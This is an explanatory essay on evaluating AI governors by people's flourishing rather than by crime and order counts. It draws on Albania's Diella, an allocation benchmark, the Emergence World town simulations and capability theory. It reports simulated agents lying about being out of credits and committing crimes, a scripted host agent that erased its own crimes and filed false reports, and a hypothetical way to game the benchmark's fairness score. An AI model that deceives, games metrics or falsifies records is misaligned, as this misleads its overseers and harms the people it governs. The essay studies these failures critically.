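# Scoring AI Governors on Flourishing Rather Than Order Alone

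## What an AI governor is, and what a score of one is for

An AI governor is an AI system, or a group of AI agents, that makes or applies rules, allocations or sanctions for a population. The population may be real, as when a housing office uses software to rank applicants, or simulated, as when researchers put a language model in charge of a town of software characters. A governor's score measures how well it governs. The easiest measures to collect are order metrics, which record how little crime, unrest and rule-breaking there is. A society can do well on all of them while its members go hungry or have no say in anything. The alternative is to measure flourishing, meaning how well people's lives go in several respects at once. Theories differ on which respects count, and this disagreement accounts for much of the difficulty in scoring governors on flourishing.

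An AI governor's power depends on what people have delegated to it. At the low end, it advises officials. Albania's government plans an AI assistant for each of 83 members of parliament, and the law firm McCarthy Tétrault lists the assistants' duties as transcribing sessions, briefing members on what they missed and suggesting responses in debate. Such an adviser counts as a governor only to the extent that officials adopt its output without much thought. A more powerful system allocates resources by deciding who gets a job, grant or contract. A still more powerful one sets the rules, or enforces them by issuing fines and stopping payments. A system need not gain these powers in that order, since it may enforce parking rules that it had no part in writing. Errors reach people more directly as the system's power increases. An official can ignore bad advice, but a wrongly stopped payment leaves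 a household without money that week.

### Albania's AI minister

The best-known real case is Diella, a digital avatar of a woman in traditional dress. According to EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, unveiled Diella on 11 September 2025 as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, to oversee public procurement (the state's buying of goods, works and services). IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reports a promise that Diella would gradually take over procurement decisions, removing opportunities for bribery. Fortune (2025) reported that parliament passed the cabinet's programme with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted the vote.

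Diella has much less power than its title of minister suggests. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that guided citizens through the government's online services. In February 2026 Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found that it was technically still a chatbot, and an Albanian IT expert told Shehu that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. In August IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Diella would "eventually" help to evaluate tenders, but that the government had not yet fully explained how. In November Rama launched a new model of centralised procurement. His speech, which appears in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, describes an electronic system that the government is now ready to start building. Diella is to oversee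 the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending ceilings and the evaluation of bids, and to assemble each company's file from more than 40 public registers. Humans are to keep making the decisions. The public broadcaster's report of 17 November, Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, still calls Diella a minister, but for now Diella is at the advising end of the range, and much of the system it is to advise on does not yet exist.

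Researchers have delegated far more to AI in simulation. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes Emergence World, where AI agents voted on proposals for their own society. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a language model decides who gets work.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should hand real decisions to AI. On 25 November Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of turning "life-critical" decisions over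 to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written against any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that people should have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei responded the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that he called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering free will, and said the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ..." Axios stood by its report. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Amodei also accused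 rival executives of repeating slogans about human control, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

Those who favour delegation, as Mills describes them, compare it to self-driving cars and argue that people should drive less once statistics show that the software is safer than human drivers. That argument relies on an agreed measure, deaths per mile travelled. Government has no such measure, so anyone who claims that an AI system would govern better needs to explain what "better" means. If Amodei is right that people should not give up self-determination in exchange for better government, no score is high enough to justify a handover, although a low score can still rule one out.

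### The vocabulary of measurement

An *indicator* is a measured quantity that stands for one aspect of how a society fares. Rama gave several for Albanian procurement in the November speech. One was the share of contracts that drew only one bid, which was 23% in Albania, compared with 32.3% across the European Union in 2025.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. The number of bids on a contract, for example, is a proxy for whether officials steer contracts to their friends, since a lone bid is a sign that they do. The sign is imperfect, because a specialised contract may attract only one supplier even when officials are honest, and a crooked official can arrange for a second bid that is meant to lose.

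A *dashboard* is a set of indicators reported separately. Rama's speech amounted to one. Besides the single bids, he cited the share of procedures without open competition, which fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and the share of contracts that go to small and medium-sized firms, which is 93% in Albania compared with 46% in the Union.

A *composite index* is one number that comes from rescaling several indicators, weighting them and combining them. The benchmark of Shi and colleagues has a simple one. A language model hands out maths problems and factual questions, one at a time over roughly 100 rounds, to 12 recipients, which are themselves smaller language models. Receiving a task stands for receiving work, and more work counts as more welfare. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when every recipient gets the same number of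 tasks, to 1, when a single recipient gets them all. Efficiency is the return on investment (ROI), the number of correct answers divided by their total cost, and the cost of an answer grows with its length. The index multiplies the two:

score = (1 − Gini) × ROI

Shi and colleagues chose multiplication so that an allocator could not score well by giving up one goal entirely for the other.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly selection, training or rewards push a system towards a higher score. Picking the better of two finished systems applies little pressure, while adjusting one system over a million trials and keeping every change that raises the score applies a lot.

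### Three uses of a score

People want to score AI governors so they can compare them, decide whether to deploy one, and train or reward one. A measure that is good enough for comparing governors can still be dangerous as a reward. Suppose researchers test governors in a simulated town that has no winter. Every governor will look better there than it would in a real town. If they would all cope with the cold about equally well, the ranking is still right, which is enough for comparing them.

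Even a ranking needs careful reading. Shi and colleagues tested 20 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 came first with 30.13. Kimi-K2 would have won on fairness alone, and Hunyuan-TurboS on efficiency alone. The order of the arithmetic matters too. Multiplying the published averages for fairness and efficiency puts Claude Sonnet 4 first, with 33.8 to DeepSeek's 32.0, but it is fifth on the leaderboard with 27.98. Presumably Shi and colleagues multiplied the two scores within each of their 63 test cases and then averaged the results. A ranking made for one purpose also doesn't necessarily carry over to another. GPT-5-High was second on Arena, a public leaderboard of general conversational ability, but last of the 20 as an allocator.

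Deciding whether to deploy a governor takes more than a ranking, because the level of its score matters too. The governor that ranks first in the winterless town may let people freeze in a real one, and its rank would not reveal that. It also has to be compared with whatever would govern otherwise. Shi and colleagues tested a simple rule that gives each task to whoever has had the fewest so far, and it scored 36.46, higher than every model. A rule that favours the recipients with the highest returns also beat every model, scoring 31.24 with a fairness of only 0.250, which suggests that multiplying the two goals protects the weaker one less than its designers hoped. Handing out tasks at random scored 27.63, better than 15 of the 20 models. DeepSeek's first place is therefore a reason to prefer it to the other models, but not to put it in charge of anything.

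The plain rule's 36.46 would not settle the matter either, because no threshold marks the point at which recipients have enough. Behaviour under test may also not last in use, where many people would have reasons to threaten or tempt a governor. Shi and colleagues found that limits on output length pushed the models towards efficiency at the expense of equality, while threats and temptations in the prompt pushed them the other way.

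Training is the most demanding use of a score, because the score has to be right about everything the system could come to do, including behaviour that no tested system has shown. In the town without winter, training that rewards comfort will produce a governor that stores no fuel, since storing it uses resources and never adds to comfort. The allocation benchmark has a similar gap. Its published formulas appear to count a failed attempt towards a recipient's share of work just as they count a success, and after a failure the allocator passes the task to someone else. An allocator under training could therefore learn to send tasks first to weak recipients who fail in a few words, and then to a strong one who succeeds. Work would look evenly spread, and efficiency would drop only slightly because the failed answers are short, but the weak recipients would have received a string of failures.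 Nothing suggests that any of the 20 models did this, and the gap may not matter for ranking them. It could matter a great deal in training, which is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once it becomes a target.

In practice the uses overlap. A developer who tunes the next model to climb a public leaderboard is using a comparison for training, whatever its builders intended.

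### The governor's conduct and the condition of the governed

A score can measure the governor's conduct or the condition of the people it governs. Conduct includes whether it kept to the law, treated like cases alike, gave reasons and heard appeals. Condition includes whether people are fed, healthy, safe and able to take part in public life. The procurement figures in Rama's speech are about conduct, and a tender can be open, competitive and free of bribes even if the clinic it paid for has no nurses.

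Looking only at people's condition misleads for a different reason: much of it depends on things the governor doesn't control, such as harvests and luck. To credit or blame the governor, an evaluator has to know how the same people would have fared under another one. In a simulation, the evaluator can find out by restarting the same population from the same point with a different system in charge. This is almost never possible in a real country, so evaluators there will rely more on the governor's conduct, which they can observe directly. Conduct also matters for its own sake to anyone who shares Amodei's view of legitimacy, which holds that people who are comfortable under a ruler they cannot question still lack something.

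The conduct in question includes that of the people who build and run the system. Albanian prosecutors accuse senior officials of the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews reported that, as of August 2026, the investigation was still open, none of the accused had been indicted, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. A test of the software alone would not cover the alleged conduct.

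Conduct and condition are easy to confuse. In their benchmark, Shi and colleagues use the number of tasks each recipient gets as a measure of how well the recipients are doing, but that number is a record of what the allocator did. The difference matters little when the recipients have no needs. It would matter among people, since two workers with identical hours can live very differently if one of them has a sick child to pay for.

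Flourishing describes how the governed are doing, and scoring it takes a series of decisions in which earlier choices constrain later ones. The evaluator first identifies what order metrics miss, then chooses to measure what people are able to do and be and what they report about their own lives instead. The evaluator then decides whether to combine these dimensions into one number and how to aggregate across people, including any who died under the governor and so dropped out of the averages. Both steps require weights, and someone needs the legitimate authority to set them. If the score will also be used to reward the governor, the evaluator has to work out how optimisation will distort it and how to protect it. Finally, the evaluator runs the test, interprets the result, and judges how much a flourishing score can show.

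## How order measures hide deprivation

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually clear figures on how far order and welfare can diverge. It reports on five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days each. Each town's ten AI agents governed themselves by voting on proposals, so they were both its AI governor and its population. Every town had the same ten roles, rules, tools and starting resources, and only the language model behind the agents differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each powered the agents in one town, and the fifth town used all four models.

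### How the agents lived and died

The simulation tracks four needs for each agent on a scale from 0 to 100: energy, knowledge, self-care and influence. Energy falls constantly, and an agent dies when it reaches zero. To recharge, an agent has to go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. Every few days the agents present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant of credits. They can also give credits to one another or steal them. The only other way an agent can die is if a proposal to remove it wins 70% support.

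The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but nobody enforced them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which later rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs, reports that reporting a crime to the police had no effect. The instructions also listed punching and intimidation as ways to restore influence, even though they said physical violence was criminal, and they told the town's conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict". The crime counts therefore reflect the prompts as well as the models.

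Akkil and colleagues scored the towns on a dashboard of eleven indicators. These cover survival and population growth, crimes, voting, the buildings agents visited, the tools they used, public writing, declared relationships, the spread and circulation of credits, new constitutional articles, lies and other "soft violations", and new tools that the agents built. The table gives seven of the results. Its crime totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own article on the study.

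| | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 352 |
| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88.2% | 94.1% | 64.7% | 23.5% | 100% |
| Standard tools that at least three agents used | 72.6% | 76.9% | 56.4% | 21.4% | 82.1% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
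| Verified deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

### Two crimes and no survivors

The GPT-5-mini town recorded two crimes, but all ten of its agents died within seven days because they didn't do what they needed to survive. The Gemini town recorded 683 crimes, and everyone lived. A ranking by crime puts the GPT-5-mini town second of the five and the Gemini town last, behind all three towns that lost agents. The researchers' summary label for the GPT-5-mini town, "dysfunction without governance", fits badly because their definition describes a town whose population is intact.

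Hyland-Wood and colleagues read the logs and concluded that the deaths in the Grok town appear to come from lack of energy. Its agents probably did not kill each other, despite the town's 183 crimes. Some died with credits they could have spent on recharging. Theft may have hastened some deaths, but the Grok and GPT-5-mini populations seem to have died in much the same way, even though the Grok agents committed about 90 times as many crimes.

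As a more direct test, Hyland-Wood and colleagues populated the rebuilt town with agents running on a newer Grok model and ran it for three simulated days at a time. On average, four agents in ten survived when crime was unrestricted, and five in ten survived when software blocked every attempted crime. Three runs of each kind are too few to establish whether survival differed, but they show that a town's crime count can be zero while half its agents die.

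In their next study, they changed how agents stayed alive, mainly by automatically recharging any agent that ran out of energy but still had credits. With crime still blocked, all five runs ended with at least half the agents alive. In a later experiment, no agents died in five runs with 71 crimes, while seven died across 15 runs with no crime. The researchers had an interest in showing that prevention works, because two of the three designed the protocol that blocked the crimes and all three designed the rule system it used. That makes their reports of deaths in crime-free towns more credible.

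### What the counts leave out

A raw crime count also makes a town look better if its agents die early, since dead agents commit no crimes. The Gemini town's 683 crimes took place over 150 agent-days (ten agents for 15 days). The Grok town lasted about four days, so its 183 crimes took place over at most 40 agent-days. Both come to about 4.6 crimes per agent-day. Crimes also made up similar shares of all actions, 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok. The totals differ mostly because the Gemini agents lived longer.

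The Mixed town's crime count rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had saturated or that the population had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, given in Emergence AI's article, is that the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. One of the dead was Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Mira and another agent, Flora, had committed 91% of the crimes in the paper's breakdown. The same town ranked first on buildings visited, tools used, public posts and how fast credits changed hands, so adding measures of activity to a crime count would not have revealed the deaths. The study's inequality figure would not have revealed them either, because it covers only survivors.

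The Claude town is harder to judge because it had no crimes and no deaths. Its agents cast 98% of their votes in favour, which Emergence AI calls a sign of rubber-stamping. The voting rules may partly explain this, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer had backed it. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 each, so about three of the ten agents never voted on a typical proposal, and the 98% figure doesn't include their views.

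The Claude town also had the most verified deceptions. Its agents sent messages saying that they had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent one. An AI judge flagged these messages, and the researchers checked them against the ledger, which showed that the agents had credits to spend. The town's rate of deception was not clearly higher, however. It had eighteen deceptions over 150 agent-days, or 0.12 per agent-day, while the Grok town had four over at most 40, or at least 0.10. The count also treats one plea to five neighbours as five deceptions. Even with these corrections, a town with no recorded crime still had agents who lied about being in need, which the crime indicator could not detect.

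eahenle, a blogger, thinks that comparing crime totals is the wrong lesson to take from the study. A society that collapses at least comes to an end, the argument goes, while one that works can drift towards bad aims without anything visibly breaking. The study does not show that this happened in the Claude town, but its indicators would have struggled to detect it.

The most serious omission is the agents' needs. The simulation gave every agent its current levels of energy, knowledge, self-care and influence on each turn. These data could have been used to measure deprivation short of death, but none of the eleven indicators includes them. Ten agents with 5% of their energy left would score the same on survival as ten with 95%.

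The study's figures come from one representative run per town. Emergence AI says that other runs went broadly the same way, but it doesn't report how much they varied. In the rebuilt town, three runs under identical rules produced anywhere from 0 to 33 crimes, so the exact totals deserve little weight. To save money, the study used cheaper models, which newer ones have since superseded. The Mixed town's total of 352 crimes falls to 237 in the paper's breakdown by agent. Part of the gap may arise because intimidation counts as a crime on Emergence AI's project page but not under the paper's formal definition. The towns show how indicators can fail, but the agents that died in them were software, so evidence about people has to come from elsewhere.

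### Negative and positive peace

Peace researchers have had terms for this problem since 1969, when the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung distinguished negative peace from positive peace. His *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* defines peace as the absence of violence but broadens the meaning of violence. A summary of the paper by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, gives his definition of violence as the "cause of the difference between the potential and the actual". Violence is personal when one person beats another, and structural when social arrangements leave someone worse off than they need be, even if nobody intends the harm. Negative peace is the absence of personal violence, and positive peace is the absence of structural violence.

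Galtung doesn't count an eighteenth-century death from tuberculosis as violence, because it was probably unavoidable, but he does count one in a world that has the means to treat the disease. The simulated towns allow a similar comparison. The Claude and Gemini towns showed that ten agents could survive 15 days under the same rules, while the GPT-5-mini town had almost complete negative peace and no survivors.

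Many critics find the idea of structural violence too broad. It applies the word "violence" to both a beating and a badly designed clinic system, although the two have different causes and remedies, and it requires someone to decide what a population's potential was. An evaluator can avoid the argument over the word by measuring harm from attacks and harm from neglect separately, but for a real country still has to estimate potential by comparing it with similar places. GSDRC summarises Galtung as also arguing that people who benefit from an unequal structure will try to preserve it when others threaten it. An order metric then counts protest against deprivation as disorder and suppression of the protest as an improvement.

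### Officials graded on quiet

This has happened to real people under China's local governments. Minzner, a scholar of Chinese law and politics, writes that the Communist Party's leadership reacted to the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe by making its evaluations of local officials more sensitive to protest. Over two decades this grew into an extensive system of "stability maintenance", in which local governments answered protest with either concessions or repression. Both responses can reduce the number of protests, so the number alone isn't enough to tell which one an official chose.

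Chinese citizens can take grievances, such as the loss of their land, to higher authorities in Beijing. Between 2003 and 2006 tens of thousands did so, encouraged by a new leadership with a more populist style. The central government issued rules to protect petitioners but also pressed local officials to discourage petitioning. County leaders turned to coercion, and some also bribed officials at the national petitions office to delete records of petitions from their area.

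A deleted petition and a resolved one have the same effect on a county's figures. An official who expects to move on in a few years has good reason to prefer deletion, because returning the land is expensive and the penalty for a petition comes soon. Even officials who made concessions had a distorted incentive, because paying those who can cause a disturbance leaves out people who are too ill, frightened or isolated to protest. Some localities were more willing to negotiate than others, but the grading system gave them little reward for it.

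### Who keeps the record

Crime figures can also fall because the police record fewer crimes. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was about a quarter for sexual offences and a third for violence. The statistics regulator had already withdrawn its quality mark from the figures. When forces then improved their recording, recorded violence rose sharply. This made them look as though they were failing, even though the national crime survey, which asks a sample of households about their experiences, showed no matching rise.

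The rebuilt town shows the same effect on a small scale. In one set of runs, agents could report a crime only by walking to the police station, and they reported 43 of 267 crimes. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues let them report from anywhere, they reported 50 of 154, in shorter runs. Per simulated day, reports rose from 2.9 to 5.0 while actual crimes fell from 17.8 to 15.4. An evaluator who saw only the reports would have concluded that crime had risen by about three-quarters. Reporting was also dangerous. In the first set of runs, offenders committed 28 crimes against agents who had reported them.

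In their last experiment, three organisations shared the town, and the one that hosted it controlled the log. The host let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log and filed false reports against the others. Its agents committed 71 crimes. It upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed, and it punished agents 55 times for crimes that never took place. The experiment shows how far a log can depart from events, but it is not evidence that an AI governor would choose to cheat, because the researchers scripted the cheating.

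### The case for putting order first

Order still matters, and there is a serious argument for putting it first. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people who live in fear of violent death have little reason to plant, build or trade, because they can't count on keeping what they produce. A gang that extorts money from every shop in a street reduces people's income, confines them to their own neighbourhood and silences them. A government that removes the gang can reduce all three harms at once. On this view, safety is a precondition of everything else in a flourishing score, and a governor should secure it before working on the rest.

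Defenders of this view cite El Salvador most often. In 2015 its homicide rate was above 100 per 100,000 people, among the highest in the world. In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in one weekend, President Nayib Bukele's government declared a state of emergency and began mass arrests. By the official count, the homicide rate was 1.9 in 2024 and lower still in 2025. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85% of the vote, and polls in 2025 put his approval above 80%. People could cross former gang boundaries to visit relatives or look for work, and shopkeepers stopped paying for protection. A flourishing score should count these changes as gains in how people live.

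The harms of El Salvador's crackdown fall largely on people whom a homicide rate does not count. By early 2026 the authorities had arrested about 90,000 people, roughly 1.5% of the population, and the country held a larger share of its people in prison than any other. Bukele has acknowledged that the state arrested and later released about 8,000 innocent people. By late 2025 Salvadoran rights groups had counted more than 400 deaths in custody. The state of emergency suspends basic protections for anyone under arrest, and the courts can try hundreds of defendants together. The official homicide figures also exclude people whom the security forces kill in confrontations.

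Counting only deaths, the crackdown probably still saved more lives than it took. El Salvador had roughly a thousand fewer homicides in 2024 than in 2021, the last full year before the emergency. It is less clear how much of that drop the arrests caused, because the homicide rate had already fallen from above 100 per 100,000 people to about 18 by 2021.

Safety has been slower to bring the other gains the order-first argument predicts. According to the government's household survey, about 27% of households were in poverty in 2023, up from about 23% in 2019, and extreme poverty roughly doubled. The pandemic and higher food prices explain some of this, and the benefits of safety may take longer to reach poor households. Political freedom has declined. In July 2025 the legislature, which Bukele's party controls, abolished presidential term limits. In a university poll that year, about six in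 ten Salvadorans thought critics of the president were likely to suffer for it. That makes his approval ratings harder to interpret, though fear alone is unlikely to explain such high and steady support.

El Salvador's experience supports making safety a minimum that a governor must meet before any other gain counts, but not using safety as a substitute for measuring those other gains. The minimum also has to cover violence by the state, since a person who no longer fears gangs but fears arbitrary arrest is not yet safe.

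### Telling quiet from well-being

An evaluator who sees a low crime count should first find out what happened to the people who might have committed or suffered crimes. The evaluator should report deaths, detentions and departures alongside the count, and divide the count by the total time people were present. These steps would have been enough to show that the GPT-5-mini town's low count was misleading and to explain the Mixed town's apparent calm.

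Activity can help distinguish a peaceful population from one that has stopped functioning. The GPT-5-mini town had almost as little crime as the Claude town, but its agents cast no votes and wrote 12 public posts, compared with 249 in the Claude town. But the Mixed town was busy while most of its agents died, so activity is useful only alongside direct measures of need, such as energy in a simulation or food and illness in a real population.

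Where people are doing well and trust their governor, complaining is easy and safe, and some complaints succeed. An absence of complaints is reassuring only if people could easily have complained. A rise in complaints after a governor opens a new way to make them is often a good sign, but a long run of complaints that all fail, as under the dishonest host, should be investigated. Likewise, some proposals put to a vote should fail, and nobody should be harmed for opposing the winning side.

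Attempted crimes can show whether order depends on force. Agents attempted 87 crimes in the rebuilt town's first crime-free runs, and the runs stayed crime-free only because the software blocked them. The conflict mediator made 73 of the attempts, which suggests that its instructions were the cause rather than widespread grievance. In a simulation, the evaluator can also restart the town with enforcement switched off and see whether it stays peaceful. Doing this in a real city would be irresponsible, so the best substitute there is a survey of victims run by people who do not answer to the governor.

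## Counting what people are able to do and be

An evaluator who stops using crime counts has to choose whether to measure what people own, how they feel, or how they live. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1979) took up that choice in a Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?*. He asked what a society that cares about equality should try to equalise, and argued that the usual answers, goods and satisfaction, both leave out something important. His alternative grew into the capability approach. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in *The Capability Approach*, define it by two claims: that the freedom to achieve well-being is of primary moral importance, and that well-being consists in what people are able to do and be.

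### Why goods and satisfaction mislead

Sen tested the rival answers on a disabled man who gets less satisfaction from any given income than other people do. Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of everyone's satisfaction, so they give money to whoever would gain most from a little more. If the disabled man also gains less from extra money, they will give him less than everyone else, although he was worse off to begin with. The philosopher John Rawls judged people's position by their share of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. By that standard the disability makes no difference, and the man gets the same as anyone else. A rule that equalises each person's total satisfaction gives him more, but only while he is less satisfied than others. Sen then supposed that the man is as satisfied as his neighbours because he has a cheerful temperament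 or expects a reward after death. In that case none of the three rules gives him extra help, although he still can't get about.

Counting goods is misleading because people differ in what they can do with them. Sen's later lecture *The Standard of Living* (1985) describes two poor men, one of whom earns and eats more than the other but is worse nourished because he has a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease. Ranking the men by income or rations would wrongly place him ahead. Pregnancy, cold and hard labour also raise how much food a person needs. What people need also depends on custom. Sen borrowed Adam Smith's example of being able to appear in public without shame, which requires better clothes in some societies than in others.

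Wealth and health can diverge for a whole class of people. Sen cites research on Britain's early industrialisation, when the death rate fell steadily between 1780 and 1820 although working people had grown little richer. Between 1820 and 1840 they became slightly richer, but the death rate began to rise. In *Emergence World*, Grok agents died with unspent credits, and under a score based on credits they would have counted as provided for.

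Satisfaction is a misleading measure of how well people are doing because people adjust it to what they can expect. Sen imagines a person who is poor, overworked and ill but has been made content by religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. He denies that such a person is doing well. People may also stop wanting schooling or paid work when they have little hope of getting them, which Sen calls "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". Philosophers call the result adapted preferences. If an evaluator compares a confident group with a downtrodden one by how far each has got what it wants, the downtrodden group will look better off than it is.

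Sen counts happiness as one valuable thing among several, and he accepts desires as evidence of what people value. He shows that deprived people can be content, which is enough to rule out satisfaction as the only measure. He does not establish how common such adaptation is, and his argument gives no reason to ignore people who report that their lives are going badly.

### Functionings and capabilities

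Suppose two people eat nothing for a week. One is fasting and has a full kitchen, while the other has no food. Both are undernourished, so they share a functioning, but they differ in capability because only the first could eat. A governor owes the second person food. Forcing food on the first would improve that person's nutrition but take away a freedom.

The distinction between what people do and what they could do matters less for small children. They cannot decide to fast, so an evaluator should check whether they are nourished. For adults, the evaluator would ideally know both, but what they could do is much harder to find out.

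### Who decides what goes on the list

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who developed the approach alongside Sen, lists ten central capabilities: a life of normal length; bodily health; bodily integrity, including safety from assault; the use of one's senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason (the ability to form and revise a plan of life); affiliation with others; a relationship with other species and nature; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that a just government brings every citizen up to a threshold in all ten, and that no amount of one makes up for a shortfall in another. She is open to revising the list in response to argument, but intends it to apply in every country.

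Sen has always declined to write such a list. The guide *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* quotes him as opposing "a grand mausoleum to one fixed and final list of capabilities". He thinks the right list depends on its purpose, and that the people it will apply to should settle it by public discussion.

Public discussion and a philosopher's fixed list both have weaknesses as ways to choose capabilities for evaluating a ruler. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* warns against relying on deliberation that is missing some groups or dominated by conflict, inequality or misinformation. A governor that controls what residents hear could create those conditions. Adapted preferences are also a problem, since people who have never had a say may not think to ask for one. A fixed list is harder for the governor to influence, but it may omit something residents care about that the philosopher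 never considered. A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to fix, before the test starts, a short core of capabilities that the governor can't change, and let residents add to it.

### The Alkire-Foster method

In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2009), the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster turn this way of thinking into a calculation that uses two kinds of cutoff. The evaluator picks a set of indicators and gives each a deprivation cutoff, the level below which a person counts as deprived in it. For food, this might be two meals a day. The evaluator also gives each indicator a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A person's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of the indicators in which they are deprived.

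The second cutoff, *k*, is the score at which a person counts as poor. Older methods mostly used one of two extremes. Counting as poor anyone with a single deprivation tends to label most of a population poor once there are many indicators. Counting only those deprived in everything misses a person who lacks everything except good health. Alkire and Foster let *k* fall anywhere between the two. They then calculate three figures:

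H = the share of the population who are poor

A = the average deprivation score of the poor

M0 = H × A

M0 is the headcount (H) multiplied by the intensity of poverty (A). H alone is flawed because it stays the same when someone who is already poor becomes deprived in another way, whereas M0 rises because A does. M0 also equals the deprivations of the poor as a share of all the deprivations the population could suffer, so an evaluator can split it by district, group or indicator to see where deprivation is greatest.

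The best-known use of the method is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which Oxford researchers and the United Nations Development Programme have published since 2010. It covers more than 100 countries with ten indicators of health, education and living standards. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) report in *Beyond GDP* that over 50 national statistics offices have their own official versions. They also compare the method with dashboards and composite indices on eight criteria and find that only this method meets all eight. Two of the three helped invent the method, and all three chose the criteria, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the method than its wide official use.

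### Two towns with the same dashboard

An invented example shows what the method adds. Two towns each have ten residents, numbered 1 to 10, and an evaluator measures five equally weighted indicators. The table lists the residents who fall short on each indicator.

| Indicator | Deprived in Town 1 | Deprived in Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Health | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Shelter | 2, 3 | 5, 6 |
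| Safety | 2, 4 | 7, 8 |
| A say | 3, 5 | 9, 10 |

In both towns, a dashboard would show 30% of residents short of food and 20% short of each of the other four, so a composite index built from those percentages would also be the same. But the eleven deprivations are spread very differently among residents. In Town 1, resident 3 is hungry, ill, badly housed and voiceless, while five residents lack nothing. In Town 2, everyone lacks something, but only resident 1 lacks two things.

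Each indicator has a weight of 0.2. With *k* at 0.4, a resident counts as poor if deprived in at least two indicators. Town 1 has three poor residents, with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so H is 0.3, A is 0.6 and M0 is 0.18. Town 2 has one poor resident, with a score of 0.4, so H is 0.1, A is 0.4 and M0 is 0.04.

Town 1 is arguably worse because hardships make one another harder to escape. A hungry person who is also ill and homeless will struggle to earn the next meal. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* draws on the work of the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who want governments to break up such clusters of hardship until no one is clearly worst off, which is nearly the case in Town 2.

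Town 2's figure is also low because M0 ignores the deprivations of anyone who has fewer than the poverty cutoff, which excludes nine of the town's eleven deprivations. Anyone who regards each of the five indicators as a right will think a town is doing badly when all ten residents have lost at least one. Alkire and Foster accept this, writing that if every deprivation were a terrible human rights abuse and the data were reliable, one deprivation should be enough to count as poor.

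The comparison was possible only because the evaluator knew what each resident lacked. In *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, Alkire, Foster and colleagues list data on every indicator for each person as the method's first requirement. If separate surveys of different residents had covered food and safety, nobody could have told the towns apart.

### People who are governed well but have no say

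In a third hypothetical town, the governor feeds, houses, treats and protects all ten residents but lets none of them vote, complain or criticise it. Every resident has a deprivation score of 0.2, which is below the cutoff, so M0 is zero, the best possible result. The global index wouldn't detect the problem either, because none of its ten indicators covers political voice.

On Sen's view, these residents lack several things. His 1979 examples included the power to take part in the social life of the community, and having a say in how it is run is a natural extension of that. The residents have also lost much of their agency, the ability to pursue whatever they have reason to value, including aims that bring them no personal benefit. Sen points out that people do things for their country, their football team or a great-aunt, and their own well-being may hardly come into it. A resident who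 wants to campaign for a neighbour's release from prison would gain no comfort from doing so, but a governor that forbids the campaign still reduces that resident's agency.

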